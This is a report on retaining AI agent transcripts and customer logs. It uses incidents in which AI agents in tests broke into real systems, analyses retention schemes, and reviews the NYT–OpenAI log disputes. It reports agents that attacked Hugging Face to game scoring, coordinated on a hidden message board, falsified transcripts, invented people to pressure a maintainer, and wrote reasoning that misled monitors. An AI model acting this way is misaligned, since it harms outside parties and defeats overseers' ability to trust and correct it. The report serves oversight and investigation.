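The table compares the most serious incidents with a rule that deletes every transcript after 30 days. All these records came from testing, so the retention terms for customer data didn't apply.

| Incident | When it happened | What raised the alarm | Delay before the developer or tester knew | Transcripts left under a 30-day rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
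| Early Opus 4.6 | January | Gathering transcripts for METR | Six to eight months | No |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | From April | Transcript search | Three to four months for the earliest | Perhaps one of the three |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face noticed an attack | At least a week | Yes |
| Agents at AISI | July 25–28 | Network alert | Up to three days | Yes |

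The January transcript would have been gone by early March. The earliest of the other three incidents dates from April, so its records would have been gone by the end of May, and Mythos 5's records would probably have been gone by early July. The research model's output gave the date as June 2026, so its transcript would have survived until the search if the run was late enough that month.

Suppose a customer's agent had broken into someone's server in January and no monitor had flagged it. A provider that deletes ordinary logs after 30 days could not have found the break-in by searching those logs in August.

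However, these cases support keeping customers' logs longer less strongly than they first appear to. The delays were long mainly because nobody was looking for incidents. Once Anthropic started looking, it found three in two days. If it had checked every test for unexpected internet access each week, 30 days of transcripts would have been more than enough. Reading transcripts promptly has worked before. In February, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. It took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its rewards, and undid three days of training.

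However, nobody can run a weekly check for a problem they haven't thought of. Anthropic believed its models had no internet access, and had told them so. It checked only after another company's disclosure gave it a reason to. A new reason to search could arise at any time, and the search can go back only as far as the stored transcripts do.

### An alarm from the network

AISI caught its incident much faster, and without transcripts. On the morning of July 28, its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

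The alert came from general security monitoring. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. It had deliberately allowed internet access, so ordinary web traffic was no cause for alarm. Quieter misconduct might therefore not have triggered an alert.

To find out what else had happened, AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise with automated scans and human experts. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent invented several people to pressure a maintainer of the project into accepting its code, but the maintainer refused.

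The alert had led AISI to one run, and the transcripts revealed misconduct in nine more. They also showed that one agent had left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and that later agents had used them. The transcripts helped AISI work out whom to warn. It contacted GitHub, which hosted the project, and GitHub's staff helped notify the users the agent had approached.

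Misconduct was much more common here than in Anthropic's tests, so even a small sample might have revealed it. Someone who read ten of the 122 runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 59% chance of seeing at least one of the ten that involved misconduct.

AISI's experience also suggests that Anthropic could have discovered its break-ins without transcripts. Its tests were supposed to have no internet connection, so any traffic to an outside address was a sign of trouble, and a simple network alarm could have caught the first case in January. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. But an alarm would have shown only that a machine had connected to the internet. Anthropic would still have needed the transcripts to learn what the model had done there and to whom.

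### The inquiry at OpenAI

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the incident before OpenAI did. The Decoder reports that OpenAI realized its models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behavior, when Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems, but not the activity at OpenAI that led to it. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had set up a message board on an internal system. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they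 could trick it. Early accounts had said the agents wanted to steal the answers.

Despite the restrictions already described, METR's investigators got a lot of data. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning, a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board, and free access to its models, of which they used roughly $400,000 worth. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when the first data turned out to have gaps.

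The choice of transcripts mattered here too. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that helped organize the attack without carrying it out. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set.

The investigators then tested how complete this set was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that their agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it because many had small gaps. This is a better check than finding known incidents again, because the sample comes from a separate record. Anthropic could similarly pick outside connections at random from its network logs and check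 whether its search had found the matching transcripts.

METR lists several other limits:

- Transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The investigators had to estimate when each action took place, and OpenAI said that it couldn't reconstruct the times within the time and computing power available.
- About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that the investigators couldn't question or run again. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.
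- The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on this same model.

The investigators had little choice but to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because many were millions of tokens long. A person would need roughly 100 hours to read two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. But GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule it out.

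Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

On June 26, an agent gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, and OpenAI later gave METR the transcript. If OpenAI had deleted logs after 30 days, it would have deleted the transcript on July 26, five days after disclosing the incident. That would have been enough time to stop the deletion, but only because Hugging Face had noticed the attack quickly. OpenAI has also said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and transcripts from that month would have been deleted before the attack began.

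METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That should let METR check whether similar behavior happened at other times, which it couldn't do at OpenAI.

### Stated reasons and real motives

Transcripts are most valuable when they include the model's reasoning. Without it, METR could hardly have worked out why hundreds of agents joined the attack. Many of the agents wrote openly about wanting to cheat. But investigators can trust such reasoning too much, as the Anthropic case illustrates.

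In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company withdrew this explanation in September, saying that it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had since run experiments on Mythos 5, starting from the transcript of the PyPI incident.

Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence from one run by itself, judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's output had clearly described only 1% of them that way. The model could recognize the evidence, but during the task it almost always explained it away or ignored it.

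Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. If the model was acting on a belief that it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have made it more cautious. Stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It stopped trying to upload the package to the target system only when Anthropic told it outright that the system was live, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to put the package.

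So the stated belief had some effect but doesn't explain the behavior well. Another test points to momentum. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came just before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. When Anthropic paused the run and asked about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, compared with 27% when the question was described as a private note. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was being misleading, and its attempts to read the model's internal activity were inconclusive. The transcript therefore doesn't prove whether the model was sincere or lying.

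A transcript also records only one of the ways a run could have gone. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its research model had stopped attacking when it recognized a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original transcript alone would have made it seem much more careful than it was.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI reached a similar view about stated reasons in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They put Mythos 5 into simulated copies of the British test. It often attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model says it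 is in a simulation.

That seems right for incidents on the real internet. In a simulated copy, though, a model's statement that it is in a simulation is correct, so its rate of misbehavior there may be less useful for predicting how it would behave elsewhere.

Written reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as people. Anthropic ran one of its monitors for stored transcripts on the PyPI incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped in the research model's incident, which the monitor would probably have missed if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. Investigators should therefore run the monitor on each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

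How far an investigator can trust the reasoning may also depend on how the developer trained the model. Anthropic found this spring that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some runs. It tries to avoid this because a model trained that way could learn to hide its reasoning. Investigators should ask whether this happened to the model they are studying.

### What a useful log contains

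The investigations were slowest or least certain where records were missing. Judging by those gaps, a log of an AI agent's work should include:

- **The full instructions and settings.** Anthropic could see that its prompts had set no limits on where to look for the flag. AISI found that faulty prompts in some runs had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. A log should also say which safeguards were switched off.
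- **Every action and its result, each with an exact time.** With these times, METR's investigators wouldn't have had to reconstruct the order of events across a thousand agents.
- **The exact model version, and a number for each run that other systems also record.** An investigator can then match a message, a file or a network connection to the agent behind it.
- **Whether the agent could reach the internet, as measured during the run.** Anthropic's first search depended on working out which runs might have had access. If each transcript had recorded this, a simple filter would have found the January run.
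- **The model's reasoning, marked so that a reviewer or monitor can leave it out.**
- **Safety flags, and what people decided about them.** Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. It can find such mistakes only if it keeps the dismissed flags.
- **Any gaps.** If a system restarts and loses ten minutes of activity, the log should say so. Otherwise a reader may assume that nothing happened.

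The developer should keep at least one of these records where the agent can't change it. Network logs are a good choice because a separate system writes them. The developer should also keep a working copy of the model so that it can be run again. Anthropic learned by rerunning its research model that the model's restraint was mostly luck, but METR couldn't rerun the main model at OpenAI.

A developer that runs its own tests can collect the model version, the text going in and out of the model, the agent's commands and the network logs. When a customer's agent misbehaves, the provider knows the model version and has whatever text passed through its service, but the commands may have run on the customer's machines, where the network logs are also kept.

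## Whether misuse can be detected and investigated if the provider holds no logs

A provider that stores nothing can still check a customer's request for misuse, because its model has to read the request to answer it. But comparing that request with last week's, or finding out what a thief did with a stolen password, is possible only if somebody kept a copy of the earlier requests and can decrypt it.

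### One request under four arrangements

Suppose a bank's software sends an encrypted request to a provider's model to find faults in some code. The provider decrypts the request, runs automated safety classifiers on it and sends back the model's reply. The bank's contract determines what happens next.

Under ordinary retention, the provider logs each prompt and output in its own storage, usually for 30 days. Automated systems can then scan the request alongside others, and if they flag it, approved staff can read the text. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes an optional record that shows eligible customers each time an employee viewed their text. The record gives the reason and the employee's department but not their name, and it leaves out automated scans. On Amazon's cloud, where the data stays with Amazon, Amazon staff may review flagged traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1, according to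 AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

Under plain zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic's classifiers assess each request separately. Anthropic keeps the results, but its staff have no text to read after an alert. As at OpenAI, ZDR does not cover some features, such as file uploads. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists these exceptions.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) adds a selective log. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* (2026), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide and announcement, describes roughly these steps:

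1. A classifier refers an exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and output and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, where they expire after 30 days.
3. OpenAI keeps an index entry that says where the record is, but no copy of it.
4. If the automated systems find a problem, OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

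The customer gets the full alert and can investigate. Except for possible child abuse images, OpenAI staff see the content only if the customer shares it, for instance to appeal a suspension.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) also use the customer's storage but seem to keep more. Automated systems analyze "a rolling window of traffic" for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether it receives a signal too. It also doesn't explicitly say that the log is complete, but EFS is meant to satisfy a retention rule that covers every prompt and output. AWS makes the same distinction on its own cloud, where it normally stores all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 but only flagged traffic to most OpenAI models.

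| | Where the text is stored | Who holds the encryption keys | What the check can read | What the provider learns | Who can read the text after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retention | Provider's storage | Provider, or customer by choice | All requests in the log | The alert and the text | Approved provider staff |
| Plain ZDR | Nowhere, unless the customer keeps a copy | Nobody, as there is no stored text | One request at a time | Classifier result | Customer, if it has a copy |
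| PSP | Customer's storage, for selected exchanges | OpenAI, plus customer by choice | Each request, then related ones | Category and severity | Customer |
| EFS | Customer's storage by choice | Customer by choice | A rolling window of traffic | Not stated | Customer, if it chooses automated review only |

OpenAI began a phased roll-out of PSP on September 22, 2026, according to Convective. OpenAI now lists PSP in its developer documentation, which also cites the technical white paper promised for that month. Anthropic's documentation lists EFS beside the older arrangement, now called "Legacy ZDR". But AWS's page for its European Sovereign Cloud still lists support for customers' own keys and storage as a planned feature. Eligible customers there have ZDR until December 31.

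### Customer-held keys

Encryption with a customer-held key usually has two layers. OpenAI says that in its version, it generates a data key to encrypt the text, and a master key managed in the customer's cloud account encrypts the data key. To read stored text, the provider's software needs the customer's key service to decrypt the data key.

A customer that controls its encryption key can refuse the provider access to its data. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* states that Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour after a customer disables its key. If the customer deletes the key, Anthropic can't recover the data at all.

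But an encryption key protects text only while the text is in storage. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026) points out that software written by the provider still has to decrypt and read the text to scan it, wherever it is stored. The customer has to trust that this software sends out only what the provider promised.

Hardware could reduce the need for trust. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a privacy engineering team at OpenAI, discusses two techniques. Confidential computing isolates a running program from the machine's owner, and remote attestation lets the machine prove which program it is running. A customer could then check that only the agreed scanner reads its text. The talk's outline doesn't mention PSP. One difficulty it lists is software updates. Each update changes the program, so someone has to inspect the new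 version before customers can rely on the proof.

EFS may not be enough for some customers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions private, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under the 30-day rule. With EFS it could keep the questions in its own storage, but Anthropic's software would still read them.

### A thief with three companies' credentials

Suppose a thief steals the API credentials of a bank, a retailer and an insurer, all customers of the same provider, and sends 20 requests through each account. She uses the bank's account to ask about weaknesses in a hospital's software, the retailer's to write a remote-access program, and the insurer's to learn which of her actions the hospital's security tools would detect. Twelve days later, the hospital finds the program on one of its servers.

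The thief works from her own computer, so her requests never pass through the three companies' systems and won't appear in any logs their software keeps of normal use.

Under ordinary retention, the provider still has all 60 requests. An investigator can search the logs for an unusual line from the program and find the retailer's account. Searching for the hospital's name might then lead her to the other two accounts. She can read the model's replies to the thief, warn all three companies and tell the hospital which weaknesses to fix first. If the hospital had taken 40 days to notice, the provider would have only the text it had flagged or otherwise preserved.

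Under plain zero data retention (ZDR), the provider can tell the retailer that someone used its account for something suspicious if the request for a remote-access program set off a classifier. Only the thief has the text, unless she used a feature that stores data. She may also have practiced on her own account. Anthropic notes that ZDR in its coding tool, Claude Code, doesn't cover sessions under a personal account, so those might still be in its logs, but an investigator would need some way to connect them to her.

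Under PSP, the result depends heavily on which requests the system stores. Suppose the classifiers refer three of the 60 and the system samples 1% of the rest. These rates are guesses, because OpenAI's announcement gives none. The system would then have about a 44% chance of storing at least one of the other 57 (1 − 0.99<sup>57</sup> ≈ 0.44). The retailer might find the program in its storage, but most of what the thief did through the bank and the insurer would be missing. PSP should do much better against best-of-N jailbreaking, because every variation asks for something forbidden and the classifiers should refer many of them.

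Under EFS, if the log is complete, each company has all 20 requests made through its account. Questions about a hospital's software would look odd in a bank's traffic, so the system might well raise an alarm before the hospital does. The bank's security staff probably know its normal work better than Anthropic's reviewers would, and they can cancel the credential at once. But they can't see that the thief is also using the retailer's and the insurer's accounts.

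PSP and EFS both clearly improve on plain ZDR here, because the provider's software puts at least part of the thief's activity where the victims can read it.

### Patterns across customers

Connecting the three accounts would require comparing different companies' traffic. Both providers give attacks spread across accounts as a reason for their systems, but they may mean accounts belonging to one customer, and neither announcement says whether the software can compare traffic across companies.

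Under PSP, OpenAI might see three alerts for cyberattacks, but it couldn't connect them from the labels alone. If 5,000 businesses used the system and 1% of them had a false alert each week, there would be 50 false alerts alongside the three real ones. The network addresses behind the requests would be more useful, if OpenAI keeps them and the thief used the same one each time.

The provider's software could also search every customer's storage for the line of code that the hospital found. It would return only the names of customers with a match, and the provider would then ask those customers for the text. EleutherAI's experiment with hidden training data worked similarly. Customers would want strict limits on such searches, since the same tool could look for the name of a secret merger.

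Providers can also study use across customers by summarizing conversations. Anthropic introduced one such system, Clio, in 2024 to study how people use Claude. A model briefly describes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system groups similar descriptions, has a model label the groups, and hides groups that are too small. Analysts look at the groups instead of reading conversations.

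This could show that requests for remote-access programs had doubled, or that hundreds of accounts were sending much the same prompt, but it would be of little use to the hospital. The thief's 60 requests would probably disappear into large groups about software security, and the system should hide any group small enough to contain only her requests. Nobody could reconstruct the program or the order of her requests from a group's label. The summary might also wrongly describe her work as authorized testing if she told the model that the hospital had hired her to test its defenses.

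A provider could keep a summary of each request, labeled with the account's name. An investigator could then find all three accounts by searching for the hospital, if the summaries mentioned it. But these summaries would also be a log, and many ZDR customers would object to them. The provider would also have to write each summary while it still had the text, before anyone knew which details would matter. If the summary contained only "wrote a remote-access program", the hospital still wouldn't know how to recognize other copies.

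### If the customer is the attacker

An alert sent to a guilty customer may simply warn it to be more careful. The provider can still block requests as they arrive or close the account. But under PSP, OpenAI would have to decide whether to close the account based only on a category and a severity, and the customer could appeal with selected records that made it look innocent.

The index gives OpenAI some protection against this, because OpenAI could ask for a particular record and treat a missing one as suspicious. If the index also held a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, OpenAI could tell whether the customer had changed the text. Convective's description doesn't mention fingerprints.

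OpenAI forbids customers to set rules that delete the records before 30 days have passed. A criminal who controls the storage could presumably ignore this requirement. Cloud companies sell storage that blocks deletion until a set date, and AI providers could require customers to use it. But the customer might still make the records unreadable by disabling the encryption key.

When Anthropic stores the text itself, it can avoid this problem by re-encrypting the relevant text under a key other than the customer's. It does this in rare cases, such as an investigation of severely harmful content. Customers with Access Transparency are notified within two business days. This reassures honest customers, but a criminal would also learn that Anthropic is investigating. Similarly, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a suspicious customer, but it has to give the customer written notice first.

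Ordinary retention is therefore much better than either new system for investigating a guilty customer. Providers can reduce the risk by vetting customers carefully before giving them ZDR, PSP or EFS, but a company that passes may still have a dishonest employee. The new systems could work well in that case, provided the employee isn't the one who receives the alerts.

### Measuring missed attacks and false alarms

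Neither OpenAI's announcement of PSP nor Anthropic's announcement of EFS gives the share of attacks the system catches or the number of its alerts that are false. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, written before either roll-out, found that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its criteria for calling something unsafe. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, thinks such systems are entirely feasible to build and that the hard part is verifying them.

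An auditor could measure false alarms by asking the customers' security staff, who read the flagged text anyway, how many alerts turned out to be harmless.

Missed attacks are harder to count, because the auditor has to examine traffic that the system didn't flag. Plain ZDR keeps none of it. PSP's sampled records could help if the sampling is random, and EFS should have a full month of traffic, but in both cases the auditor would need each customer's permission. She would also have to read an enormous amount, because attacks, like poisoned documents in a corpus, are too rare to turn up in a modest random sample.

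Staged attacks would be more practical. The auditor could open accounts for several invented companies, with the provider's consent but without telling the monitoring team which accounts were hers. If the system caught 180 of 200 attacks, the true detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably be between 85% and 93%. She wouldn't have to read any real customer's text. She should spread some of the attacks across several of the invented companies to test whether the software can connect them.

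## What keeping and disclosing logs costs

A provider that keeps logs pays to store them, and pays again when a model reads them to look for misuse. The amount of storage it needs is:

tokens a day × bytes per token × days kept × copies

Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 173 terabytes of text a day. Keeping two copies of everything for 30 days would require about 10,400 terabytes. Amazon has charged its largest customers about $21 per terabyte per month for ordinary cloud storage, so this storage would cost about $218,000 a month.

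The table uses the same prices for reading logs as for reading RL transcripts, which are 10 cents per million tokens for a cheap model and $3 for a stronger one.

| What the provider does | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Stores 7 days of logs | $51,000 |
| Stores 30 days of logs | $218,000 |
| Stores a year of logs | $2.7 million |
| Has a cheap model read 2% of new text | $2.6 million |
| Has a cheap model read all new text | $130 million |
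| Has a stronger model read all new text | $3.9 billion |

The 2% is roughly the share of transcripts that Anthropic's first filter passed on to Claude in its wider search for break-ins. Even with a filter like that, reading costs about 12 times as much as storing everything for 30 days. Google would pay less than these list prices for both, but storage would be the larger expense only if Google could read its logs very cheaply.

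The storage estimate could be much too high or much too low. An agent's software often resends the whole history at every step, so the token count includes the same text many times, though the provider needs to store it only once. Images take up far more space per token than text. A one-megabyte picture may count as about 1,000 tokens, which is 1,000 bytes per token. If one token in a hundred came from such pictures, the logs would be three and a half times as large.

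A provider can save on storage by compressing its logs, but this makes them harder to search. OpenAI (2025) told a court that it compresses ChatGPT conversations before moving them to long-term storage, which leaves only a few details, such as the date, searchable. To find every chat that mentions *The New York Times*, it would have to decompress billions of them.

Saving money is therefore a poor reason to delete logs after 30 days. Privacy and the risk that a court will demand the logs are better reasons, and both arose in the lawsuit that prompted OpenAI's statement.

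### Searching OpenAI's training data under supervision

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, saying the companies had copied millions of its articles. Other news organizations joined in, and the case is now part of a larger one that includes suits by authors. Judge Sidney Stein presides over it in Manhattan, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence. The news organizations wanted to know how many of their articles OpenAI had trained on, and how often ChatGPT reproduced them for users.

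The first question required a search of the training corpus. In September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company didn't have tools to search it efficiently. They proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the other side's lawyers and experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided. The News Plaintiffs (2026), as the news organizations call themselves in the case, say the first week had nearly a dozen disruptions. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running.

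In November 2024, the *New York Times* told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all its programs and search results from one of the machines it was using to search OpenAI's training data. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the *Times* asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the *Times* shouldn't have been storing its searches. OpenAI says that no data was lost and that the *Times* only had to run the searches again.

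Neither side says that any training data disappeared, but repeating days of searches is a burden when the experts have to fly across the country to do it. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself. An outside searcher should have her own storage, where the developer's staff can't alter her results. A list of matches takes very little space, and the developer could check it for confidential text before she takes it away.

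The plaintiffs later came to believe much of this work had been unnecessary. They say OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data for their articles, as part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe. The project dealt with regurgitation, in which a model repeats training text word for word. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI engineer, answered questions about these tools under oath in April 2026, in a second session that Wang had ordered after finding him badly prepared for the first.

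The public version of the plaintiffs' filing blacks out most of what Monaco said, so outsiders can't tell how quickly OpenAI could have used the tools to answer the plaintiffs' questions. OpenAI told the court that Giraffe was meant for a different but closely related question. Even if the company had no suitable tool, it could have built one. At the prices used earlier, the computing to build a text index of 100 trillion tokens costs between about $50,000 and $270,000, which is probably far less than two years of legal argument cost both sides.

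### The order to stop deleting chats

The plaintiffs asked for ChatGPT logs in May 2024. In January 2025, after learning that OpenAI was deleting some of them, they asked Wang to order it to keep them all. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymize them. By May 2025, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order.

*Order* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI, from May 13 on, to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted." The company had to keep a chat even if the user had asked to delete it or a privacy law required its deletion.

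In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's list of who was affected. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with ZDR. A person who had deleted a chat about her divorce was therefore worse off than a company whose data OpenAI had never stored. Willison expected the order to make some API customers switch providers.

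The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the order forced it to disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and to businesses, schools and governments. Wang denied the request in a second *Order* on May 16. At a hearing later that month, she said that the order wouldn't last forever and that nobody would make the data public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

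On June 3, OpenAI (2025) took its objection to Stein, calling the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and unsupported by evidence. He left the order in place on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he reasoned that the court could infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

Some users may well do that, but people also delete chats about illness and money. It mattered to the lawsuit whether deleted chats contained copied articles more often than the chats OpenAI kept. OpenAI later searched a sample of logs, on Wang's orders, to help settle whether it had destroyed evidence, but the result is also blacked out.

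The two sides eventually agreed to end the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9, released OpenAI from the duty as of September 26, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the plaintiffs had listed, most of them small news sites.

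The plaintiffs say that OpenAI never fully obeyed the order. They accuse it of deleting billions of logs, some after the order, and say Monaco admitted that OpenAI had considered how to comply and then taken no steps. If they are right, OpenAI deleted many users' chats as promised, but it may have destroyed evidence that a court had told it to keep. OpenAI in turn accuses the *Times* of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models.

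### Twenty million conversations

Saving chats for a lawsuit is much less intrusive than giving them to the other side. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) says the final sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and left out business and API customers.

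The plaintiffs needed a large sample because they expected relevant chats to be very rare. They and their expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. At the lower rate, a sample of one million would contain about ten relevant chats, too few for a good estimate.

OpenAI thought the plaintiffs should get only 0.01% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations. In October 2025 it proposed finding these with search terms and by looking for runs of words shared with the plaintiffs' articles. Automated classifiers would count what people used ChatGPT for in the rest, so nobody would have to read them. The plaintiffs demanded the whole sample.

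In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from all 20 million logs and hand them over, and in December she refused to reconsider. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that she considered even unrelated chats potentially relevant, because OpenAI's defense depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. The company argues that training on the articles was "fair use", which US copyright law permits. She thought three safeguards protected users well enough: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and limiting by court order what the parties could do with the evidence.

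OpenAI appealed to Stein. It cited an earlier case in which an appeals court stopped the handover of thousands of wiretapped calls because nobody had first picked out the relevant ones. It also noted that Wang had refused to make the *Times* hand over its employees' AI chats. The *Times* had claimed reporters' privilege over those chats, which is a stronger legal protection than ordinary privacy, though that difference would do little to reassure a user who had asked ChatGPT about her immigration status.

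Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents. He considered the users' claim weaker than that of people whose calls the government had tapped, because the users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI.

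OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but the plaintiffs would have had to rely on searches by a company they didn't trust. They could have written the search programs themselves and had OpenAI run them on its own machines, as EleutherAI did with its hidden training set. They could also have planted altered copies of known articles among the logs to measure how many the search missed.

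OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. It had used an AI redaction tool with extra layers added, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The plaintiffs complain that this version still hides the names of some of their own websites.

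The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations they had chosen. OpenAI had deleted over a million of these, or about 5%, before it could deliver them. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The plaintiffs put that group at 5% too, but it is closer to 4%. Their expert says the replacements made the sample less representative, particularly of chats in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online.

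In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. The logs dated from before OpenAI added a filter to block copied text. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI had collected 78 million of them, without identifying details, by June 2023. After resisting the request for months, OpenAI said in May that this dataset had been on the machine for inspecting training data for over a year. If so, the plaintiffs already had access to those logs but didn't know what they were. This is a good reason to require an inventory with any large handover.

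### Where the case stands

On July 9, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI by barring the company from relying on the 20 million conversations and telling the jury that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying of their articles. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the *Daily News*, who accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence". In MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), the company defends the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it spent producing evidence.

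OpenAI could store 30 days of logs on the scale of Google's traffic for about $2.6 million a year. Disclosing logs in a single lawsuit can cost as much as years of storage for a smaller provider.

Stein dismissed some of the *Times*'s claims in August. In September, the Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs asked him to rule without a trial that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed their copyrights, and OpenAI filed its own arguments on fair use the same day. The news organizations opposed the companies' position in October, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Rijo (2026) writes in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling in early November.

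OpenAI said in January 2024 that regurgitation was "a rare bug". After almost three years and more than 100 million disclosed conversations, the public still doesn't know how often it happens. The courts could publish an overall rate without revealing anyone's chats.

### How well removing names protects people

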